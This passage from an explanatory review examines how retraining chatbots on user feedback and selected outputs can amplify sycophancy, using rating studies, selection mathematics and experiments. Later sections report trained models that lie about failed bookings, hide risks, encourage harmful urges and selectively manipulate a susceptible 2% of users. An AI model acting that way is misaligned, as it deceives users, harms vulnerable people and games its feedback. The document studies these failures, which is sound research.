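Some conversations also showed signs that harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations better than average, but those who had acted on the model's words or accepted its moral judgement gave much lower ratings. This is partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify the second group, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it well. Still, the two results together suggest that users rate a harmful conversation poorly once they notice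 the harm, but may rate it well before then.

The ratings don't show whether the worrying answers caused the approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Everyone gave a rating, so self-selection among raters could not affect the comparison. In one experiment, 804 participants read a dispute and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that this person was in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

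| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7 scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7 scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues show that the same flattery can raise a rating and make people less inclined to apologise. The researchers measured intentions directly after the conversation, so it is unknown who later apologised or whether a friendship suffered. The second experiment also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The first experiment is clearer about who was at fault but less like real life.

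Widely used models often flatter users in these situations. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 Reddit posts in which, according to the forum's vote, the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

Users' approval probably differs little from the benefit they get in much of what they do with a chatbot. Someone who runs code the chatbot wrote quickly learns whether it works and can rate it accordingly. The risk that approval and benefit differ is greatest when the outcome arrives late or never becomes clear, as with advice about a marriage. If users also react most often in such conversations, many of the labels will come from them.

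### What paid annotators and website visitors prefer

A company could rely on hired annotators instead of user reactions, but annotators have preferences of their own. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and their colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers to the same prompt. They asked whether the preferred answer was more validating, meaning that it went further towards endorsing the user's claim. They also separated valid claims from invalid ones, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. Each gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

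| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers who imagined the requests were theirs | 18,060 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 12,759 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 32,891 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest, and in every dataset the most common result was that both answers validated the user equally. In the two datasets with larger gaps, people strongly favoured validation when the user had a fact right, as they should. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the popular explanation of sycophancy, that people prefer flattery and models learn it from them, is too broad. They also warn that a reward model trained on many correct claims could learn to reward agreement in general,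 even when the user is wrong.

The last column is the most worrying for anyone who wants to learn from users. When a user's view of a moral or personal matter was invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23 points, while crowdworkers favoured it by only three. The gap also varied with the stakes, rising from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena but falling from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Since the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, these differences can't be attributed to who chose the answers. The small gaps in Community Alignment suggest that careful collection can produce preferences that reward flattery very little.

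Language models also provided most of the labels in these studies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items, but nobody asked the original users whether they had felt flattered. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that the research they reviewed also failed to measure how people perceive the answers. They recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", where this hasn't been measured. Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring it, since their participants rated the answers themselves.

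### The case for listening to users

Users are often better placed than annotators to judge an answer because they know things an annotator can't. A bakery owner, for example, knows that she has already signed the lease, that her oven is electric, and that she asked for a short answer because a customer was waiting. An annotator who reads the exchange later may well prefer a polished paragraph about rent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up on having people compare two revisions because the answers were too long and the subjects too specialised, and even their expert annotators could not guarantee that a fix had introduced no new error.

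Hired annotators also favour validating answers. Overall, the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did so slightly more than visitors to Chatbot Arena. Training with an automated judge instead of people can also encourage inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small Llama model to satisfy them. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They had chosen the values because these seemed likely to produce this result, so the experiment shows that it can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

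Many users also recognise flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas or by presenting their own writing as someone else's. Others compared its answers with those of a rival model or wrote instructions to stop the praise. But some users, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation, and the researchers argue that removing it entirely would be a mistake.

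Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to sycophancy, so their sample over-represents people who had noticed it and cared enough to write about it. Forum posts, like thumbs-up ratings, come only from users who choose to react. The annoyed user who posts on Reddit and the grateful one who clicks a heart may be different people, or the same person on different days, so a company that reads only one of these channels will get a skewed idea of what its users want.

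### Why ratings can't show what training on them would do

To predict the effect of training on a rating, a company would need to know how the same user would have rated a different answer at the same point in the conversation, but a log contains only the answer the user received. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that each rating in their data applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer the user liked.

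Ratings can mislead when dissatisfied users are less likely to rate some kinds of conversation than others. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's answers about spreadsheets, and 80% are satisfied with its answers about their relationships. Satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time in both cases, as do dissatisfied spreadsheet users, but only 0.2% of dissatisfied relationship users leave one. The recorded approval is then 80% for spreadsheets and 95% for relationships. Something similar could have raised the ratings of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. Their check by subject area makes it less likely that the subject alone explains the difference, but people who confide in a chatbot may have different rating habits from others who discuss the same subject.

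The proportion of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New models or a change in who gives ratings may have contributed. The researchers point out that users have less reason to complain as models make fewer basic mistakes, so emotional or dependent conversations could make up a growing share of the ratings even if they became no more common overall.

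Even if users do prefer such answers, the result depends on how the company turns ratings into a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. The raw thumbs data suggested that stronger selection would raise the share of disempowering answers, but it neither raised nor lowered the share by much. A company that gave more weight to raw ratings might get a different result.

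Logs also have a limit that a larger sample would not remove. They contain reactions to the mix of answers the old model gave, and training changes that mix by making some rare kinds of answer common. If the old model seldom gave a certain kind of flattery, the log has few ratings of it and no record of how people would feel about hearing it every day.

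## What theory predicts when models are retrained on selected outputs

A mathematical model can show where many rounds of selection would lead, which chat logs can't, but it requires assumptions about which answers the company keeps and how well the next AI model learns from them. The simplest version includes only two kinds of answer.

### A chatbot with two kinds of answer

Suppose every answer is either flattering or frank, and a share s of them are flattering. The company keeps a flattering answer for training with probability a and a frank one with probability b, and the next model reproduces the mix in its training data exactly. Its share of flattering answers is then

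s′ = as / (as + b(1 − s)).

The pattern is easier to see in the odds, meaning flattering answers divided by frank ones:

s′ / (1 − s′) = (a/b) · s / (1 − s).

Each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by a/b. If 10% of answers are flattering at the start, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a/b is 1.2, the first round raises the share only to 11.8%. Ten rounds multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which brings the share to 41%. Twenty rounds multiply the odds by about 38, which brings the share to 81%. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real product.

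Only the ratio of the two keep rates matters, so a company that keeps 6% of flattering answers and 5% of frank ones gets the same result as one that keeps 60% and 50%. Small preferences at different stages can also multiply into a larger one. If users react to flattering answers 10% more often, and a later filter passes them 9% more often, the combined ratio is about 1.2. If the same ratio favored frank answers instead, ten rounds would cut the share of flattering answers from 10% to under 2%.

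Now suppose that a fixed 20% of every training set is outside data, such as answers written by contractors, of which 10% are flattering. Setting a = 1.2 and b = 1,

s′ = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.2s / (1 + 0.2s).

The share stops changing when s′ = s, which gives 0.2s² + 0.036s − 0.02 = 0 and a share of about 24%. This long-run share depends heavily on the amount of outside data but not on the starting share. Even a model that flattered 81% of the time would fall back towards 24%.

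| Outside data in each training set | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 81% | 100% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| 50% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Outside data limits the drift without removing its cause. At 20%, the model still ends up more than twice as flattering as the contractors.

### Many kinds of answer

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general case. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged ones. In their model the user sees K candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward, a number for how much the user likes it.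 The next model trains on the picks. As K grows very large, the new distribution of outputs becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) under pₜ).

This is the old distribution multiplied by exp(reward) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the two-type example, flattering answers have a reward 0.18 higher than frank ones, because exp(0.18) is about 1.2. The effect is weaker when K, the number of candidates users choose between, is smaller. With two candidates, the first round raises a 10% share of flattering answers to 10.8% instead of 11.8%.

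Expected reward rises because the reweighting favours outputs that score above average. For very large K, the average of exp(r) grows in each round by its variance divided by its current value, and Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for any K of two or more. The model therefore improves fastest while its outputs differ most in reward. In the two-type example, this variance grows until half of the answers are flattering, then shrinks. Eventually only the outputs with the highest reward remain, and if several tie, they keep their original proportions relative to one another. Selection only reweights what the model already produces, so a kind of answer with probability zero stays at zero, even if users would have liked it.

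The formula also connects repeated selection with RLHF. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies the starting distribution by exp(r/β), so t rounds of selection give the same result as one RLHF run with a penalty of β = 1/t, as Ferbach and colleagues point out. Twenty mild rounds are thus equivalent to a single run with the very weak penalty of 0.05. Something similar should happen when a company uses RLHF itself but penalizes distance from its latest model each time. Each new model stays close to the previous one, while the distance from the first model keeps growing.

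To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator that had learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed a plane, the generator collapsed to planes over ten rounds. In the other experiment, which is more relevant to chatbots, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Although this rule didn't favour any class, the classes became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some of them. Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions roughly even while the reward still rose. Because the images were selected by formula, these experiments test the mathematics of selection but not how people choose.

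Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in reference data keeps the model within a fixed distance of that data. Their proof requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates users choose among. With four candidates, that is under a quarter. The two-type model settles with far more selected data than that, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image generator from people who deliberately chose misleading examples.

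### How unrewarded traits spread

CIFAR-10 classes grew unequal because class went together with confidence. The general rule takes one line to derive. Let g be any measurable trait of an answer, such as its length or whether it contains an emoji, and let w = exp(r) be the weight that selection gives to the answer. The average of g after selection is E[gw]/E[w], where E means the average over the old model's answers. Subtracting the old average gives

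change in average g = (E[gw] − E[g]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w].

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have higher weight. When rewards differ only a little, the change per round is close to Cov(g, r), the covariance of the trait with the reward. If selection runs continuously instead of in rounds, the trait grows at a rate of exactly Cov(g, r).

The covariance formula is part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Alan Robertson had found the formula independently in 1966, in work on dairy farming. A breeder who selects cows for milk yield also changes every inherited trait correlated with it. Similarly, retraining a chatbot on outputs selected for one trait changes the other traits that are correlated with it and carried over by training.

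Suppose half of the flattering answers in the two-type example contain an emoji, but only a fifth of the frank ones do. Emojis then appear in 23% of all answers. After twenty rounds, flattering answers have gone from 10% to 81% of the total, so emojis appear in 44% of answers, even though the company's selection rule ignores them. OpenAI's models acquired one such unintended trait, a habit of mentioning goblins.

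The rule also casts some doubt on the conclusion that Meta's characters inherited their growing emoji use from the conversation history. The conclusion may be right, but hiding emojis from the reward model doesn't make the reward independent of them. If answers with emojis also had warmer wording, and the reward model favoured warm wording, selection alone would have spread the emojis.

Covariance measured once won't predict the distant future, because it changes as the mix of answers changes. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) makes the same point about biology, where the Price equation in its most abstract form contains too little information to follow selection over several rounds. A company would have to measure the covariance again for each new model.

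### Why RLHF can amplify sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance rule to prompts in which the user signals a false belief. An answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. Let s be the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers, m₀ the same average among correcting ones, and m the average over both. Ideal RLHF then changes the share by

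s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / m.

With s = 0.1, m₁ = 1.2 and m₀ = 1, this gives the 1.8-point rise in the first round of the two-type example. The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the model gives both kinds of answer equally often and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. A biased reward should therefore change a model's answers about a fact less if the model nearly always states the fact correctly than if it does so only about half the time.

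Strong and weak training can shift a model in opposite directions on the same prompt. Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 0.1, while agreeing answers get 0, except for one in a hundred that the reward model scores at 5. Correcting answers have the higher average reward. Under weak training, with a strong penalty of β = 10, the difference in averages matters most and agreement declines. Under strong training, with β = 1, the rare high-scoring answers raise m₁ to about 2.5, against 1.1 for m₀, and agreement increases. A company that checked only the average reward would miss this increase.

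The same difficulty arises one step earlier, when the reward model learns from comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, its average reward favours agreement when the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive. A few strong rejections can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the average reward favours correction.

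To measure how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model generate several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest. This supports the mechanism well, although the 128 scored answers were written under instructions to agree or correct, so they may differ from what a model would produce unprompted. The result also fits Anthropic's finding that choosing the best of 32 answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, since increases on some prompts could cancel out decreases on others.

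Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy increases when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens in training on thumbs-up clicks. An annotator who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that agrees with it, and the user is the person most likely to share it. Meta's comparison of preference datasets is consistent with this conjecture. Visitors who rated answers to their own questions on Chatbot Arena favoured validation of invalid moral claims far more than crowdworkers did, but those datasets differ in many other respects.

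They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to make m₁ equal to m₀. They prove that this changes the trained model the least of all ways to prevent an increase in sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### When the model changes the data it learns from

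So far, users' reactions have been fixed and only the model has changed. Performative prediction covers the wider case, in which releasing a model changes the behaviour it has to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the field, which Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. Its examples include a video recommendation that makes people watch the video, and a forecast of light traffic that turns out wrong because it draws drivers onto the road.

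In this theory, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Retraining picks the θ with the smallest loss on the latest data. At a stable point, retraining on D(θ) returns the same θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. An optimal point is the θ with the smallest loss when each model is measured on the data people produce in response to it, and it can differ from a stable point.

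Suppose a chatbot puts effort θ, between 0 and 1, into Welsh, and z measures the demand for Welsh in its logs. Let the loss be ½θ² − θz, where the first term penalizes effort and the second subtracts its benefit. For any fixed demand, the best effort is θ = z. But people use Welsh with the chatbot only to the extent that it handles Welsh well, so say z = 0.8θ.

A company that starts with full effort sees a demand of 0.8 and lowers its effort to match. On the existing data, this looks like a small improvement, from a loss of −0.30 to −0.32. After the release, demand drops to 0.64 and the actual loss is −0.19. The next round lowers the effort again. After ten rounds effort is about 0.11, and it continues towards zero, the stable point, where the loss is the highest possible. Each cut looks right on the data available at the time, and only a trial that deliberately offered more Welsh would reveal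 the mistake. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can settle reliably at the worst available point, so this outcome does not mean that retraining is out of control.

The condition for settling uses three numbers. Sensitivity, ε, is the furthest the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss rises away from its best point on fixed data, and L is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change by one unit. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

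ε < γ / L,

and the distance to that point shrinks in each round at least by the factor εL/γ. In the Welsh example γ and L are both 1, so the factor is 0.8. Put roughly, people must react to the model less strongly than the training corrects it.

Large language models don't meet the requirement on curvature, so for them the condition indicates what matters but doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reviews examples in which retraining diverges when the factor exceeds one, and notes that retraining can destabilise quickly if the data jump instead of changing smoothly. Such a jump would occur if users tolerated a chatbot's growing flattery for months and then all left in one week.

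*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney et al., 2017) describes an early simulation of this kind of loop in recommender systems. Simulated users chose items from lists the systems gave them, with imperfect knowledge of what they would enjoy. Some systems trained once, while others retrained on choices that their own earlier lists had influenced. Retraining made users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in how much they enjoyed what they chose. A company looking only at clicks could easily have mistaken its users' convergence on popular items for their taste.

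### Incentives to change the users

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model to people as they are, from steering, which changes people so that the model does well. A model can steer without planning anything, as long as the training procedure favours models whose side effects improve their scores.

A recommender trained to predict clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable, perhaps by driving away those with unusual tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the incentive to make users more predictable hidden if the training procedure never acts on it, and they show that changing the procedure can reveal it.

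In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next step, which makes it easy to predict. A learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make a smaller one later. Ordinary training, which corrects each prediction by its immediate error, almost never produced this behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to predict above 0.5, even though success was measured the same way as before. Learners that happened to make their own later predictions easier scored better, so the procedure copied them.

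In a simulated news service, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately but also changed the users faster. Their interests drifted further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The simulation included drift by design, so the result shows only that the outer round of selection increased it. Rotating the learners among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

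An A/B test resembles that outer round because its results include each version's effect on its users' habits. Chatbot companies compare a handful of versions rather than large populations, which should make selection for such effects weaker. But that selection could still happen even if the reward model doesn't reward engagement.

### Why this differs from model collapse

People often discuss training on a model's own outputs as model collapse, the degradation of models that learn from text or images made by earlier models. In the standard experiments, nobody selects the outputs by preference, and the damage comes from errors. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified: too few samples, a model too limited to represent the data, and imperfect training.

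Retraining on too small a sample can eliminate rare kinds of answers. If one answer in a thousand is of some rare kind, a sample of a thousand answers has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that perfectly fits a sample with none will never produce that kind again. Over many rounds of retraining, the unusual answers gradually disappear, leaving only typical ones.

Unlimited samples and perfect fitting would stop that process, since each model would copy the last, but selection would continue. The two-type example assumes both conditions, and flattery still spreads. Biologists make the same distinction between genetic drift, in which small populations lose variants by chance, and natural selection, which consistently favors some variants over others. A company can therefore avoid collapse by collecting more data and still see its chatbot grow steadily more flattering.

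*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of them conflicting, and argues that the popular fear of collapse rests on unrealistic conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives several of the eight. One is that variety shrinks towards zero, which selection on outputs alone would also cause. Another is a catastrophic fall in performance, which such selection need not cause, because the model keeps improving on the measure used to select outputs.

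Whether retraining on unselected outputs does harm depends a good deal on whether new synthetic data replace the old data or are added to them, as *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Filtering out bad outputs is another popular remedy, but Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that it can speed up collapse when the filter compares outputs with a small, biased set of real examples, because it then discards rare but valid material. Chatbot companies may run the same risk when they judge outputs against conversations from a pool that excludes most business use.

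### What happens when the assumptions fail

The least plausible assumption is that user tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model currently produces. If the model trains only on selected outputs, the process has many possible end points, one for each kind of output. A kind that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and users' tastes takes over completely. Users then prefer that kind of output, so asking them would not reveal a problem. If every round includes enough reference data, the process has a single end point, regardless of where it starts.

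It is less clear how much outside data is enough. The proof relies on a limit to how far one round of retraining can magnify a difference between two models. When the sharpness of users' choices is set to 1, that limit is about 139, so a guarantee based on it alone would need more than 99% of the training data to come from outside. This is a loose worst-case estimate, but it means a company can't use the theorem to show that 20% is enough.

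Tastes can also change in the opposite direction. Suppose users tire of flattery, so that the ratio a/b is 1.2 when flattery is very rare and falls evenly to 0.8 when every answer flatters. The share then settles at 50%, where the ratio is 1, even without outside data. The complaints on Reddit about ChatGPT's flattery suggest that some users would tire of it, but this would limit its spread only if their complaints affected what the company keeps.

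The assumption that each model fits its training data perfectly mostly affects how fast the predicted change happens. If each update moved the model only halfway towards its training data, the two-type example would need about twice as many rounds to reach the same share. Companies may also restart each version from an older base model, as Meta did with its characters. Habits then pass to the new version only as far as the new training teaches them.

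In practice, selection involves more than one reward. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs and then the public selects again, each with its own preferences. With only two types of answer, the two selection ratios multiply. If users choose flattering answers 1.2 times as often as frank ones, but the company's filter keeps them only 0.8 times as often, the combined ratio is 0.96, and flattering answers fall from 10% to about 5% after twenty rounds. A fairly mild filter can therefore reverse the effect of users' preferences, provided that it targets the right trait.

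Human selection can have a different effect when a model also trains on the outputs of other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's outputs. For a model on its own, more selection always brings it closer to its users' preferences. When two models interact, more selection for one can weaken or even reverse that effect, because it also changes the other model's outputs, which the first model then trains on.

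The formulas also leave out people who notice a problem and correct it, as Meta's team did when emoji use rose during its 15 versions. The correction can be smaller if it is made early. After one round of the two-type example, keeping frank answers 1.2 times as often as flattering ones restores the original share. After ten rounds, restoring it takes either a single round at a ratio of 6.2 or ten rounds at 1.2. The covariance rule applies to every trait of an answer, but a team can correct only the traits it measures.

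## What happens when researchers retrain models on user feedback

The predictions so far assume that a model learns whatever its users' reactions favour. Researchers have tested this assumption by training or steering models with feedback and comparing them with the originals. Few could experiment on a product's real users, so most used old conversation logs or simulated the user with a second language model.

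### BlenderBot and the choice of signal

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot online for the public and later released the conversations. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages from August 2022 to January 2023, together with what users wrote next. They ignored explicit ratings and trained a separate classifier for each of several implicit signals, such as whether the user replied or whether the reply sounded joyful. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate responses and answered with the one that the classifier scored highest.

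The experiment did not change the chatbot's own roughly three billion weights. It therefore shows what each signal selects, the first half of rejection sampling, but not what a model would learn from the selection.

Crowdworkers compared the selected responses with BlenderBot's usual ones. The win margin is the percentage of comparisons the selected response won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 labelled the behaviours, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

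| Signal used to select responses | Win margin | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot as released) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| User replies | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply has at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Reply is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| Reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

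Selecting for any user reply produced more controversial messages than the other signals did, and people didn't prefer the resulting chatbot. Pang and colleagues suspect that provoking people makes them more likely to answer. Selecting for long user replies had the largest win margin but also made the chatbot unfriendly more often, so a company that looked only at preferences would have chosen this signal and missed the side effect. Selecting for joyful replies gave nearly the same margin with half the usual share of controversial messages, but a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice.

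All the signals made the chatbot ask more questions. Pang and colleagues suggested that releasing the new version and collecting users' reactions to it could correct this kind of excess, but they didn't try it.

### Gains from users' corrections

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on requests from the WildChat logs. When a user's next message asked for a better answer, the model used that message to rewrite its first answer. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the rewrite over the original using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The model also received a summary of each user's earlier conversations.

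OpenAI's o3 model compared the Llama models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers on conversations kept out of training. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons, and the model trained on rewrites that used the users' feedback won 52%. A model trained on rewrites that ignored the feedback won 46.3%, so most of the gain came from training on rewrites, and the feedback added 5.7 points. In a small check with ten people, the feedback-trained model beat the original 72.6% of the time.

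When Jin and colleagues left out their quality filter and trained on the raw feedback, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to only 2.5. The filter relied on reward models, so the trained model learned from users mainly where their feedback matched previously collected preferences. Training on conversations from 1,268 users also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

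The researchers had no suitable logs for mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong but not how to fix it. Training on 10,000 of these exchanges raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

These are real gains, but the data were fixed and the model was retrained only once. The tests covered personalisation, instruction following and reasoning, so an increase in flattery could have gone unnoticed or even raised the personalisation score.

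### Ratings as the whole reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) removed most of these protections in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models in repeated rounds, with simulated users' ratings as the only reward. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all test conversations. Another copy of it played the users, except in the action-advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini rated the answers.

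| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What earns a high rating | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge, for instance to gamble, drink or steal | Support for the urge | Encouraged it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or table, which fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the error | Claimed success, or discouraged the booking |
| Action advice | Doubt about a risky step, such as trying cigarettes | A harmful choice that the user then enjoys | Left out the risks |
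| Political questions | A political opinion | Agreement | Agreed, even with extreme views |

In each round the latest model held new conversations, and the simulated user scored its answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Most runs used 160 conversations per environment, which makes ten of each. The researchers then updated the model by Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs only single ratings and so suits the clicks companies actually collect. For a response y to a prompt x, with a rating f of +1 or −1, KTO reduces

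loss = 1 − σ(fβ[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − z₀]),

where z₀ measures how far the model has already moved from the reference model overall. A thumbs-up makes the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and a thumbs-down makes it less likely.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme until the ratings stopped rising. The method could only reinforce what the model happened to write, so occasional slight lapses in a mostly well-behaved model must have been enough to start the process. The same pattern appeared in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights. An earlier variant of the experiment, which trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably, so the harm is unlikely to have come from something specific to KTO.

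### When only a few users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups, because most people who tell a chatbot that they want to stop drinking would probably not reward it for encouraging them to drink. Each user's message came with a short background profile, like the notes a chatbot with memory keeps. Some profiles suggested a gullible person who depended on the chatbot, and the others suggested an independent person. Only the users with the first kind of profile rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour.

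When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model still learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the profiles didn't mention gullibility, so the model could evidently pick up other cues.

A small calculation shows why so small a minority can matter. Suppose a share p of users raise their rating by g when the model endorses what they want, and the rest lower theirs by c. A model that can't tell users apart gains from endorsing only if

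pg > (1 − p)c.

If 2% of users are susceptible, endorsing everyone increases the total reward only if the other users' displeasure is less than 1/49 of the susceptible users' pleasure. But a model that recognises the 2% can endorse only them and avoid the penalty, however strongly the others would object. The profiles and memory notes that make a chatbot more personal also make this targeting possible.

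Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before answering, after training it with users of whom 10% were susceptible. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not involved written reasoning. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, as the researchers point out, so these passages are poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate users.

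### When the model can't tell who wants validation

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the case in which users hide what they want. Zhang and colleagues used RLVER, an existing system for training empathetic chatbots, in which a simulated user's emotional reaction is the reward. In its standard set of user profiles, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with this share at 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%. The training method, GRPO, rewards a response according to how it scores against other responses in the same situation. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

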